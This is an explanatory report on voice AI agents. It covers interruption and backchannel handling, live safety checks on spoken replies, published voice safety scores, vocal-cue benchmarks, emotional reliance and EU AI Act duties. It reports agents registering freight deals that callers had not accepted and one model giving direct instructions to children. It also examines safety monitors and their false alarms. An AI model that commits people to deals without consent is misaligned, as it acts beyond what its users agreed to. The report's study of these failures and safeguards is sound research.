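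Backchannels such as "mm-hm" caused the most trouble. After one, the agent should continue from the word where it stopped. OpenAI's models did this in 7 to 31 percent of cases. The Gemini 2.5 models did so in 62 to 68 percent, but the newer Gemini 3 models did so in only 13 to 32 percent. The failures included restarting the sentence, saying something new, and thanking the caller for following along. Task performance also declined as conversations got longer in 24 of the 26 configurations compared with the baseline.

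### When "ok" closes a deal

Handling a backchannel badly matters more when the agent can commit the caller to something. In November 2026, Popoca Moran and colleagues reported 15 calls per system in which the recorded trucker spoke over the agent. Each call included two real interruptions, two backchannels and two control moments when nothing played, each one second into a stretch of the agent's speech.

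| | Pipecat | LiveKit | GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped for an interruption | 26 of 27 | 22 of 22 | 25 of 26 |
| Median time to stop (ms) | 344 | 878 | 1,242 |
| Stopped for a backchannel | 26 of 28 | 21 of 22 | 20 of 29 |
| Stopped when nobody spoke | 0 of 28 | 0 of 22 | 13 of 29 |
| Resumed as if the backchannel were an answer | 10 of 26 | 5 of 21 | 1 of 19 |
| Registered a deal | 12 calls | 13 calls | 10 calls |
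| Registered a deal without the trucker's acceptance | 5 calls | 7 calls | 1 call |

All three systems stopped for real interruptions. The cascades also stopped for almost every "uh-huh", and the text model then wrote a new reply with the "uh-huh" recorded as a turn. GPT-Live often pauses on its own, so the backchannels may not have caused all of its stops. When it resumed, it continued the same sentence about half the time.

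Altogether, the agents registered 13 deals that the trucker hadn't accepted. Five came after an "ok" or "sí, sí" spoken over the agent. The other eight came after a fragment of a longer sentence that wasn't an acceptance, or after a line in which the trucker hadn't yet accepted, so better recognition of backchannels wouldn't have prevented them. These are small counts from one recorded speaker, with default settings and no statistical test, and one person classified the replies after backchannels. They show that the failure happens, but they can't give a reliable rate.

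Developers can change those defaults. LiveKit's *Adaptive interruption handling* uses a model of the caller's voice to separate backchannels from real interruptions. Pipecat can require several words before the agent stops, though Popoca Moran and colleagues warn that this would also let the agent keep talking over a flat "no". Both options control when the agent stops talking but don't determine whether the caller has agreed to anything.

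### What to say first, and what to repeat

An agent should start a message with what the caller most needs to hear. For the cataract patient, the symptoms that need assessment should come first and the reassurance second. This order may alarm some patients for a few seconds, but if they cut in early with "okay, thanks", they will miss only the less important part. Short messages help for the same reason. None of these studies tested a different order, so this recommendation is an inference from where the losses occurred.

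If an interruption cuts off a warning, the agent should answer the caller and then return to the warning before the call ends. Since prompts didn't achieve this, the developer needs to keep the list of required points outside the text model. Ellis and colleagues propose such a list, with each item open until the agent has covered it, but they haven't tested it. Salimi and colleagues count it as an error to re-explain something that an impatient caller has asked to skip. That rule is sensible for explanations, but the agent should spend one more short sentence on a warning about stomach bleeding. If the caller still refuses to listen, the agent should record the warning as undelivered and offer to send it in writing.

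Another option is to make the warning impossible to interrupt. *Interruption Handling*, a guide from Smallest AI, suggests this for safety information, legal disclaimers, payment confirmations and one-time codes. This guarantees that the words play, but not that the caller takes them in. It is also dangerous if the system discards what the caller says during the warning, such as "I'm allergic to that". The method suits a single sentence, provided the agent keeps listening while it speaks and responds afterwards. It may also be justified for opening statements required by law.

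An agent should never treat a backchannel as consent. Before it registers a commitment, the software should check that the full terms played, that the caller answered after the question ended, and that the answer was an acceptance. Popoca Moran and colleagues recommend putting these checks in the code of the tool that registers the commitment, because a text model with a faulty record will follow its instructions and still get the answer wrong. An "mm-hm" is enough to answer "Do you have a pen?", but for a payment or a medical procedure, the agent should ask for a clear yes.

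The agent should also read a commitment back before acting on it: "That's 18,500 pesos, Monterrey to Laredo. Do you agree?" A sample prompt in Salimi and colleagues' benchmark includes this rule for bookings and other irreversible actions. Hearing which figure the agent is using also lets the trucker correct a misheard number.

A read-back takes perhaps ten seconds, including the caller's answer and the agent's delay. One read-back before a deal is hardly a burden, but reading back 20 separate facts would add more than three minutes, irritate callers and train them to say yes without listening. None of the three studies measured how much repetition annoys people. It makes sense to reserve read-backs for prices, doses, dates, identities and anything that is hard to undo, and to confirm minor details in passing ("Tuesday, fine, and what time?").

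If the caller interrupts a read-back after the price but before the destination, the agent can resume from the start of the unfinished phrase instead of repeating the whole read-back. It should then ask the caller to confirm all the details, because a "yes" given halfway through covers only what the caller had heard by then.

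## Safety checks on speech as it is produced

Any voice agent will sometimes start to say something it shouldn't, such as a wrong dose or encouragement for a dangerous plan. A live check tests speech for safety during the conversation, so that the system can stop or correct the agent before the caller hears the rest. How much the caller hears before the system intervenes depends mainly on what the check examines and how long it takes.

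### Four places for a check

A check on the caller's audio can detect crying, slurred speech or panic, most of which a transcript leaves out. The check needs a model that can interpret sound, and the developer may have to send it the audio. OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* explains that GPT-Live does not automatically pass the call's audio to its backend model. To detect answering machines, OpenAI suggests copying the incoming audio to a second session that classifies it during the call. A safety check could work the same way. It would not delay the conversation, but its result might arrive after the agent has replied.

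Researchers are still working out how much hearing the audio helps in judging whether speech is safe. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) has audio models score the safety of synthetic spoken dialogues from the audio, the transcript or both. Each unsafe dialogue differs from a safe one in exactly one turn, so any difference between their scores must come from that turn.

Checking a transcript of the caller's words takes much less computation. The health assistant in *ECHO* (2026) first checks messages against fixed text patterns, which takes under a millisecond. If a message mentions medication close to a term for self-harm, the assistant shows the patient's emergency contacts without calling the language model. On a phone call, the same check would be affected by the speech recogniser's mistakes. Fixed patterns also miss meaning that depends on what someone said earlier, so ECHO uses a trained classifier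 to check messages that match none of them.

In a cascade, the developer can check the planned text before synthesis. This is the only point where the system has the exact words of the reply and the caller has heard none of them. The check can't detect a mispronounced drug name or a cheerful voice reading bad news. With GPT-Live, a developer can check the text that the backend returns, but the voice model may paraphrase it afterward.

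A check on the outgoing audio covers what the caller will hear, including its tone, but it comes last and so leaves the least time to act. Checking a transcript of the agent's speech instead is cheaper. GPT-Live supplies the transcript in fragments, and OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* warns that these can arrive unevenly and with only approximate timings. A developer's server can attach to a running call, follow the transcripts of both sides and send commands, according to OpenAI's guide to server controls.

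### How much the caller hears first

An agent speaking 150 words a minute takes six seconds to say a 15-word sentence. If the system produces speech only as fast as it plays, a check that needs the whole sentence can't begin until the caller has heard all of it.

Many systems produce speech faster than it plays, so a check can begin before the words have finished playing. If the check waits for *n* words and takes *c* seconds, and there are *L* seconds of playback left (the lead) when those words are ready to check, the caller hears about *n* / 2.5 + *c* − *L* seconds of speech before the check finishes, at 2.5 words per second. If the result is zero or less, the check finishes by the time the words start playing.

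*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) gives two timings for *c*. Llama Guard 3, a small safety model, took 0.15 seconds to return a bare "safe" or "unsafe". The paper's own guard took 1.57 seconds because it also wrote a reason and, where needed, a question for the human in charge. Both guards were reviewing the actions of text agents, so the timings are only stand-ins for checks on speech. The table applies them to a 15-word sentence.

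| How the system produces the sentence | Lead (s) | Heard before the quick verdict | Heard before the reasoned verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| In step with playback | 0 | 6.15 s, about 15 words | 7.57 s, about 19 words |
| One second ahead of playback | 1 | 5.15 s, about 13 words | 6.57 s, about 16 words |
| All the text in the first half-second | 5.5 | 0.65 s, about 2 words | 2.07 s, about 5 words |
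| The same, but held until approved | not applicable | nothing, after an extra wait of 0.65 s | nothing, after an extra wait of 2.07 s |

The half-second figure is for a text model that writes 30 words a second. The table also leaves out the time it takes to stop the sound.

Holding speech back delays the caller less than the last row suggests, because the caller waits only once per reply. While one sentence plays, the system can write and check the next. A short opening sentence reduces the wait. "Don't take ibuprofen with these" is five words, so at the same writing speed the quick check could approve it in about a third of a second. The sentence then plays for two seconds, and in that time even the reasoned check could approve a 15-word second sentence. There is therefore little excuse for letting a cascade give callers unchecked speech about medicine or money.

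A full-duplex model may have a much shorter lead over playback. It keeps adjusting what it says to what it hears, so it would often have to discard speech produced far ahead. OpenAI's migration guide gives the example of a player with one second of audio still queued when generation ends. If that lead is typical, the caller hears 13 words of a 15-word sentence before a sentence-level check can run. Checking every five words would cut this to about three.

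OpenAI offers developers two approaches. They can check the transcript while GPT-Live keeps talking, or hold the audio in a buffer until a check approves it. For the first, OpenAI suggests using a small model with low reasoning effort. Buffering keeps unapproved speech from reaching the caller, but it delays everything the agent says, including the quick reactions that would lead a developer to choose a full-duplex model. It makes most sense to buffer only the risky parts of a call, such as an answer about a medication dose.

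### Judging half a sentence

Checking a few words at a time reduces how much of an unsafe answer the caller hears, but it makes it harder to judge whether the answer is unsafe. If a pharmacy's agent begins, "You could take a double dose tonight...", the sentence might continue "and you'll be fine" or "but that would be dangerous, so wait until morning." In the second case, a check that stops the agent after "tonight" turns a safe answer into unsafe advice, because the caller hears the suggestion without the warning. The caller may also take the pause for the end of the sentence, whereas a reader can usually see that a text reply has broken off.

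Most research on this problem covers text shown on screen as the model writes it. *SentGuard* (2026) checks about a sentence at a time, as a compromise between acting early and having enough meaning to judge. Other guards score every token, the word or part of a word that a language model produces at each step. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) estimates how harmful the likely continuations would be, without waiting for a violation to appear. Its guard intervened on time more often and missed fewer unsafe replies than a comparable guard trained to find the point where harm begins.

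Intervening early can also stop text that is still harmless. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compared where guards intervened in 300 replies with where human annotators marked the start of unsafe content. Two existing guards, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and SCM-7B, tended to intervene before the marked point, which is consistent with reacting to suspicious keywords. NExT-Guard's interventions matched the human marks more closely.

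The training data may explain some of this. According to *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), nearly every harmful reply in typical training sets is harmful from its first word, so a guard can score well by judging the user's question and ignoring the answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* added 106,043 corrective examples to its English training data and labelled every unsafe reply from the point where harm starts. To test a live check, developers of voice agents need the same kind of examples, with safe and unsafe answers that start the same way.

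### GPT-Live's safeguards

During a conversation, OpenAI checks both what the user says to GPT-Live and what the model generates. When the system detects potentially unsafe content, it can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation. OpenAI has also built automated monitors for conversations that could help someone cause biological or chemical harm. These monitors may end the call, and may degrade the service for people who repeatedly abuse it.

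Steering is the least disruptive of these measures, because the caller may notice only a change of direction, but it is also the least certain to work. When a developer sends GPT-Live a correction during a call, the model may respond before it has used the whole instruction. If the next few words could do harm, the application has to stop the playback. Text resources work well for someone looking at the ChatGPT app but don't help someone on an ordinary phone call. A spoken message reaches both, if the wording is right. When exact wording matters, OpenAI recommends playing a verified recording, because the model may paraphrase what it is asked to say or not speak at all.

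After any of these interventions, as after a barge-in, the system also has to correct its record of what the caller heard.

### What OpenAI's evaluations measured

OpenAI tested GPT-Live on two sets of spoken prompts and compared it with Advanced Voice Mode. One set came from voice conversations that users had agreed to share. OpenAI removed personal details, transcribed the audio, generated replies and scored them for safety. For the other set, it wrote difficult cases based on its safety policies and converted them to speech.

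Each cell in the table gives the score for the relevant version of Advanced Voice Mode, then the score for its GPT-Live successor. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 1. Emotional reliance means depending on an AI for emotional support in a way that harms the person's life or relationships.

| Category | GPT-Live-1, real prompts | GPT-Live-1 mini, real prompts | GPT-Live-1, synthetic prompts | GPT-Live-1 mini, synthetic prompts |
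|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.95 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.60 → 0.94 | 0.63 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.47 → 0.81 |
| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.79 → 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.72 → 0.89 |
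| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.71 → 0.96 |
| Hate | not reported | not reported | 0.87 → 1.00 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Gore | not reported | not reported | 0.61 → 0.97 | 0.80 → 0.96 |

The gains on illicit behaviour and self-harm are large and appear in both sets. The two scores that fell on real prompts were GPT-Live-1's on emotional reliance, from 0.88 to 0.82, and the mini model's on sexual content, from 0.97 to 0.95. OpenAI says neither decline is statistically significant.

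Some behavior may still have gotten worse. If the scores are shares of acceptable replies, the failure rate on emotional reliance rose from 12 to 18 percent. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts. If each model had a separate set of prompts, a difference of that size would be statistically significant at the usual threshold only with roughly 270 or more prompts per model. A smaller test could easily miss a real decline.

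OpenAI deliberately chose hard prompts and didn't weight them by how often they come up, so none of these numbers measures the rate of harm in use. A score of 0.82, for example, doesn't mean that 18 percent of ordinary conversations about feelings go wrong. OpenAI also built the real-user set around cases where Advanced Voice Mode wasn't yet giving ideal answers. This favours GPT-Live in the comparison, because a new model can look better just by failing on different prompts.

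Results on the two sets also differ for emotional reliance, where GPT-Live-1 improved by 0.19 on synthetic prompts but declined on real ones. OpenAI points out that real users bring longer histories, more ambiguous situations and persistent attempts to steer the model. Emotional reliance develops over many conversations, so the real prompts are probably the better guide.

The evaluations score the model's replies, and OpenAI publishes no separate figures for its live checks, such as how often they catch an unsafe reply, how many words of it the user hears first, or how often they interrupt a harmless conversation. OpenAI's human testers worked on the models without the system-level safeguards, which is a good way to find weaknesses in the model but leaves the live checks untested.

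### Google's voice documentation

Google has published less about the safety of its voice models in its documents for two 2026 releases. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), a model card from March, lists automated tests, human evaluations by specialist teams and an ethics and safety review. It also lists the content that Google's policies aim to prevent, including medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. But it gives no safety scores for spoken conversation and does not describe any live checks. For risks and mitigations, it refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, the general model on which the voice model is based.

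Google DeepMind's August card, *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), follows the same pattern for translation and transcription models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a newer card, dated 24 September, for the Gemini 3.8 audio models. Google may well have run voice tests like OpenAI's on the earlier models without publishing them, but a hospital or bank choosing between the products couldn't use the two cards for those models to compare the products' safety on the phone.

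### Less time to think

The pressure to reply quickly affects the model's judgement as well as the checks on it. The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet* reports results on Big Bench Audio, a set of 1,000 spoken reasoning questions. At the high thinking setting, the model got 95.9 percent right and took 2.98 seconds to respond. At the minimal setting, it took 0.96 seconds, but its accuracy fell to 70.5 percent, making errors about seven times as common. Google's developer guide, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview*, lists minimal as the default.

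For clinical calls, Ellis and colleagues rejected reasoning partly because its unpredictable delay makes conversations hard to design. Big Bench Audio doesn't measure safety, so the size of reasoning's effect on unsafe replies is unknown. But noticing that two medicines interact, or that a caller's story has changed, requires reasoning.

Newer designs try to reason without making the caller wait. Wheatley (2026), in *Google's new speech model Gemini 3.8 Live supports real-time reasoning*, describes a pair of models that reason and speak at the same time, run tools in the background and fill pauses with phrases such as "let me check that". This works well as long as the early words don't commit the agent to anything, as GPT-Live's promises of compensation did in the freight calls.

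Delegating work to a stronger model has a similar limit. OpenAI states that the delegated work reflects the stronger model's safety training, but GPT-Live still decides what to delegate and answers the rest itself. OpenAI therefore tells developers to put safety and privacy limits in the instructions for both models. Because developers can choose the backend model, OpenAI's July scores may not apply to their combination, and they need to repeat the tests.

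Slow checks are easier to fit in before an action than before a sentence. SAFETY SENTRY sorts each step an agent proposes into execute, ask or refuse. The check takes 1.57 seconds, which would be an awkward silence before an ordinary reply. Before a payment or a prescription change, though, the agent can say "one moment" while the check runs, and the caller will hardly mind. The developer should make sure the check controls the action itself and not only what the agent says.

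### When the check is wrong

A live check can also block an answer that would have been safe and useful, as *FreoStream* (2026) notes. In a text chat, the user sees a refusal and can rephrase the question, but a caller may hear a sentence break off, followed by an unrelated warning or a dead line. Someone who waited 20 minutes to get through will have to start again, and someone who was describing suicidal thoughts may conclude that nobody wants to listen.

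Small error rates add up because the check runs many times in each call. Suppose the agent speaks 40 sentences in a call and the check wrongly flags one harmless sentence in a thousand. If the errors are independent, about 4 percent of harmless calls will contain at least one false alarm. If the check wrongly flags one in a hundred, the figure is 33 percent. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in calls about sensitive subjects, so most callers would be unaffected, but people asking about overdoses, abuse or sexual health would trigger them repeatedly.

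Suppose one call in a thousand is dangerous and the check catches 90 percent of those. Among 100,000 calls, it would flag 90 dangerous ones and, at the lower error rate, about 3,900 harmless ones. If the system hung up after every alarm, almost 98 percent of the calls it ended would be harmless. These rates are invented for illustration. The guards in the studies above work on text, or text and images, so their published error rates can't be used for live speech.

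A two-stage check reduces the delay. *PGuard* (2026) scores each token using the internal state of the model that is writing the reply, so it doesn't need a separate model to check everything. Only flagged content goes to a slower guard that reasons about it. If the fast stage flagged 2 percent of sentences and the slow stage took 1.57 seconds, the slow stage would add an average of about 0.03 seconds per sentence. The few callers affected would notice a pause, which the agent can cover with a neutral phrase.

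The strength of the response should then match the strength of the evidence. A weak signal justifies steering the agent or asking the caller a question, such as "Did you say you've already taken them?" If the check was wrong, this delays the call by a few seconds, and the caller's answer often settles whether it was. Interrupting a reply needs stronger evidence, though a check can interrupt sooner when the agent may be about to state a dose. The system should rarely end a call, and only after the slower check, because it can't correct a mistake once the caller has gone. It should never hang up on a caller who may be in danger, even if the agent has to refuse the request.

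When a check interrupts the agent, the agent should finish with a complete, safe sentence. In the pharmacy example, it could say, "Please don't take a double dose. I need to correct what I just said." It shouldn't accuse the caller, since the agent's own words or the check may be at fault. If the system has to end the call, it should first say so and give the caller another way to get help.

Developers also need to measure both kinds of error on real calls, with callers' permission. Reviewing only the calls that a check stopped would reveal its false alarms but none of its misses. People should also listen to a random sample of the other calls, including some with noisy lines or strong accents, where a faulty transcript is most likely to mislead the check.

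## Tone of voice, in the caller and in the agent

A transcript can have every word right and still leave out what the caller means. In *EchoMind*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025) had synthetic voices speak sentences such as "I finally managed to finish the science project last night!" in different ways. A bright tone invites congratulations, while a sigh suggests that the speaker is exhausted and may need sympathy first. A sarcastic student might say the same words to complain about partners who did none of the work. The speaker's age can matter too. If an adult asks how to drill a hole in a wall, the agent can give step-by-step instructions, but it should tell a child that they need an adult's help.

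A plain cascade discards these differences. A speech-to-speech model receives them, but it may not recognise them, or it may recognise them and still answer as if the caller had typed the words.

### Hearing a cue and acting on it

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated these two failures by keeping the words fixed and changing only the voice. A child asked how to use a tool, an angry speaker asked about a freshly sharpened knife, and a speaker with slurred speech asked how to start a car and drive off. Before each request, the team reminded the model that the voice and background might affect the right answer. The team then played the same audio again with a direct question, such as whether the speaker was a child or an adult.

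Each cell of the table shows how often the model recognised the cue when asked, followed by how often its ordinary reply took the cue into account.

| Model | Child's voice | Anger | Slurred speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 90% / 0.5% | 44% / 0% | 61% / 13% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 58% / 0% | 27% / 0% | 93% / 3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% / 49% | 32% / 20% | 90% / 40% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% / 40% | 64% / 16% | 93% / 76% |
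| Human listeners | 99% / not tested | 91% / not tested | 98% / not tested |

For children's voices and slurred speech, the main problem is getting the model to act on the cue. Gemini 3 Pro could respond appropriately to a child, but often didn't when the only evidence was the sound of the voice. It took the speaker's age into account 40 percent of the time from the audio alone, and 85 percent of the time when a written note was added saying the speaker was a child.

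For anger, by contrast, a written note raised Gemini 3 Pro's score only from 16 to 32 percent, so anger mostly doesn't make the model more cautious. It isn't obvious that it should, because many people get annoyed while cooking. The benchmark nevertheless rewards the model for calming the speaker down before discussing the knife.

The scoring is also strict, because a reply earned credit only if it mentioned the cue, so a cautious answer that didn't mention the speaker's voice earned none. That doesn't excuse GPT-4o-Audio's result, since it gave direct instructions to every child. Most of the voices were synthetic, but using human recordings of the anger scripts raised the average score only from 5.5 to 8.5 percent.

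*Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, October 2026) looked at requests that were harmful in themselves. Its benchmark pairs first-person video, as smart glasses would record it, with a spoken request. The paper tested one small model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, on about 290 of these requests, using five synthetic voices that differed in apparent age and sex. The model answered unsafely between 68 and 72 percent of the time, with no statistically significant difference between any two voices. When the likely victim was the speaker, the rate for both child voices was 80.6 percent, no lower than for adults. A child using this model would therefore get no noticeable extra protection, though a sample of this size could miss a difference of a few points, and larger models may behave differently.

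A speaker's emotion can also change how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, so developers should repeat their refusal tests with emotional speech.

Models show the same weakness in a milder form in everyday conversation. Zhou and colleagues tested 12 models on 1,137 short scripts. GPT-4o-Audio scored highest, 3.42 out of 5, at fitting its reply to the speaker's voice. Its score rose to 4.45 when the team also described the vocal cue in words.

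Tone can influence a model where it shouldn't. *VoxSafeBench* had pairs of speakers read identical accounts of their qualifications and asked models who was more suitable for a job. In one example, Qwen3-Omni chose the male voice whichever speaker went first. In a comparison of calm and emotional speakers, Gemini 3 Pro leaned towards the stereotyped choice when the question was in English and against it when the question was in Chinese, although the audio was the same. Some of this happened because the question didn't offer "neither" as an answer, but adding that option only raised the share of neutral answers from 3 to 14 percent.

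### Training a model to use what it hears

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to pay attention to the voice. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tried this in *ParaBridge* with Qwen3-Omni-thinking, a version of Qwen that reasons before it answers. The share of replies that took account of the cue rose from 14.6 to 29.0 percent across several *VoxSafeBench* tasks. But the instruction competes with everything else in the prompt, and its effect can fade as the conversation gets longer.

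ParaBridge, the team's training method, is meant to make the effect permanent. The model first answers a recording without the instruction, producing a set of probabilities for each next token. The same model is then given the instruction and computes its own probabilities at each point in that answer. Training moves the first set towards the second. If *p* and *q* are the two sets at one point in the answer and *m* is their average, the penalty is ½KL(*p*‖*m*) + ½KL(*q*‖*m*), averaged over the answer, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The penalty is zero wherever the instruction makes no difference, so training mostly preserves the model's other abilities.

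The team trained the model on 1,000 recordings in which a child was either speaking or audible in the background. After training, the model took account of the cue in 40.3 percent of replies without any instruction. The rate for emotional speech, which the recordings didn't target, rose from zero to 56 percent. The model's accuracy at recognising vocal cues stayed at 53 percent, which suggests that it had learned to use cues it could already recognise. When the team replaced the worrying cue with a harmless one, such as an adult's voice, the trained model raised a false alarm 3.4 percent of the time, compared with 6.1 percent for the original model with the instruction.

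The gains were smallest in some of the situations that matter most on a call. The trained model took account of a child's voice in only 18 percent of replies. When it had to retain a child-related cue until the third turn, it did so 8 percent of the time. On *EchoMind*, the plain instruction worked better than the training, averaging 4.31 against 3.92. The team didn't test sarcasm, accent, intoxication or fatigue.

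The absolute scores also depend heavily on the test. With a reminder, the same Qwen model took account of emotion in 1.3 percent of replies in *VoxSafeBench* but 29.4 percent in *ParaBridge*.

For now, a developer who needs an agent to treat children differently shouldn't rely on the conversational model to do it. A separate classifier can detect the few cues that change what is safe to say, and the application can store the result for the rest of the call so that it isn't lost after the second turn. As with other live checks, if the result is uncertain, the agent should ask a question before refusing.

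### How the agent should sound

A cascade needs instructions about tone as well as words. For each of *EchoMind*'s reference replies, Zhou and colleagues had a language model write a short description of the voice, which a synthesiser then followed. A speech-to-speech model can generate the tone and words together, which gives the developer less direct control.

A reply can suit a caller's mood without copying it. *EchoMind*'s reference replies share a happy speaker's delight but answer an angry speaker calmly. Yet one of the benchmark's scores rewards a reply for mirroring the speaker's vocal style and emotional state. An agent trained to maximise that score might snap back at angry callers.

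In a 2005 driving-simulator experiment, Clifford Nass and colleagues found that happy drivers had fewer accidents when the car's voice was energetic, and upset drivers had fewer when it was subdued. This supports matching a caller's energy, though a firmer voice may be better for an upset caller who needs urgent instructions.

Warmth affects how people judge an agent. Three people rated the vocal empathy of GPT-4o-Audio at 2.49 out of 5 and that of Step-Audio, an open model, at 4.15. They found GPT-4o-Audio's voice formal and associated the softer, warmer voices of the other models with empathy. An AI judge had given GPT-4o-Audio a higher score, 3.34, so developers need human listeners to evaluate tone. Developers also need to measure whether callers got what they called for, because a soothing voice can make a poor answer seem better than it is.

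The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public rules for how its models should behave, call for lively, concise and conversational spoken replies. Under these rules, the model should also treat all accents as equally neutral and avoid exaggeration and stereotypes when a user requests an accent.

Mirroring a caller's accent is riskier than mirroring their pace, because the caller may think the agent is mocking them. It is better to let callers choose from several voices, provided each is easy to understand. *VoxSafeBench* discarded any synthetic clip in which a speech recogniser got more than 5 percent of the words wrong. This removed 9.2 percent of the African English clips but only 1.4 to 5.3 percent of the clips in the Chinese varieties. The errors could come from the synthesiser or the recogniser, and a voice agent depends on both.

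Offering a choice of voices also helps avoid gender stereotypes. UNESCO's *I'd Blush If I Could* (2019) criticised companies for giving obliging assistants female voices by default, because this reinforces the idea that women are there to serve. A single male default would also carry an assumption about which gender should hold the job.

Laughter and sighs need more restraint than warmth does. A brief laugh at a caller's joke can be friendly, but people also laugh when they are nervous or embarrassed, and laughing along is then unkind. A sigh is harder to justify because from a human agent it can signal tiredness or impatience, and a caller who has just repeated a policy number for the third time will hear it that way. Business agents should never sigh, and should laugh only when both the caller's words and their voice make it clear that they are joking.

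### Warm voices and emotional reliance

A warm voice might encourage people to depend on an AI. The best experimental evidence comes from a 2025 study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks, randomly assigning them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice. Within each group, some could talk about anything, while others received daily prompts for personal or non-personal conversations. The team measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

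Voice users appeared less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users, but this advantage shrank among the heaviest users, especially those with the neutral voice. Across all versions, heavier daily use was associated with more loneliness, dependence and problematic use, and with less socialising.

The team assigned the type of chatbot at random, but participants decided how long to spend on it. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT made anyone better or worse off. Participants used it for only about five minutes a day on average, and four weeks may be too short for a strong attachment to form.

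The results give developers more reason to watch for heavy use than to make every agent sound flat, since they don't support the idea that an expressive voice makes an agent dangerous.

Later figures suggest that strong attachment is rare but affects many people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With some 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people. The estimate covered all of ChatGPT, not just voice. The later evidence on voice comes from GPT-Live's safety evaluation, which had mixed results on emotional reliance.

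OpenAI also revised the Model Spec in October 2025 to say that the assistant should support users' connections with other people and not encourage isolation or reliance on itself. In speech, much of this depends on how the agent handles the end of a conversation. It can say goodbye warmly, but it shouldn't sound hurt, say that it will miss the caller, or bring up a new personal topic just as they are leaving.

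These concerns apply mainly to companions and general assistants that people use every day. Someone who phones a restaurant once is unlikely to become attached to its booking agent.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes the voice. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) has required deployers to tell people when they are using such a system on them.

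The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the deployer must inform everyone exposed, including children, no later than the first exposure, and may do so orally. On a phone call, the notice belongs in the opening words. The duty also covers analysis of a recording after the call. Article 50(3) doesn't require the deployer to give a reason, though data protection law may. Giving notice doesn't make an unlawful system lawful. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

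A separate rule, Article 5(1)(f), bans emotion inference in workplaces and educational institutions except for medical or safety reasons. Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines* explains that a call centre may not use voice analysis to track its employees' anger. The ban does not cover tracking customers' emotions by voice, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives the maximum fine for breaking the ban as €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, whichever is higher.

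| What the system does | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Infers a caller's anger from the transcript alone | Not emotion recognition, because text isn't biometric data |
| Infers a customer's anger from their voice | Allowed in principle, but high-risk, and the deployer must give notice |
| Estimates from the voice whether a caller is a child | Usually biometric categorisation, so the deployer must give notice |
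| Detects pain or fatigue | Outside the workplace and education ban |
| Tracks call-centre employees' emotions from their voices | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |

The high-risk category brings further duties, but the EU has given companies more time to meet them, as heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* reports. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that, under the Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems, companies can't avoid the category by calling an inferred state an "angry attitude" instead of an "angry emotion".

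An agent that adapts to a caller's mood is harder to classify. If the developer adds an anger detector or tells the model to identify frustration from the voice, emotion recognition is fairly clearly one of the agent's purposes. A general speech-to-speech model that happens to answer a crying caller more gently may not have that purpose, even though it processes the same sound. A deployer that advertises the agent's sensitivity to mood would struggle to argue that the effect was accidental. The agent can give notice in one sentence, such as "I also use your tone of voice to judge how you're feeling."

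The workplace ban matters when a call moves to a human agent, because an emotion detector that keeps analysing both sides of the line is then monitoring an employee. The system should switch the detector off at the transfer or restrict it to the caller's channel.

The ban's meaning is less clear when an agent phones someone at work, such as a receptionist or a trucker in a cab. The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly enough to include shops and cars, but its call-centre examples concern a company's own staff and customers. Until a court or regulator settles the point, the cautious choice is not to infer the emotions of people the agent calls at work.

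### Responding to emotion without exploiting it

It is reasonable to expect voice agents to respond to a caller's emotion without exploiting it. A strict critic would say agents shouldn't infer emotion at all, because the inference is unreliable and the caller never agreed to it.

Voice models are unreliable at recognising emotion, and the evidence for this is strong. The best model in *VoxSafeBench* recognised anger in only 64 percent of clips, even though the team had chosen voices that expressed it clearly. Real callers are often subtler, and a flat voice may come from depression, tiredness, a disability or a bad microphone. Even after training, ParaBridge's model reacted to an emotion in 7 percent of cases where the speaker sounded neutral.

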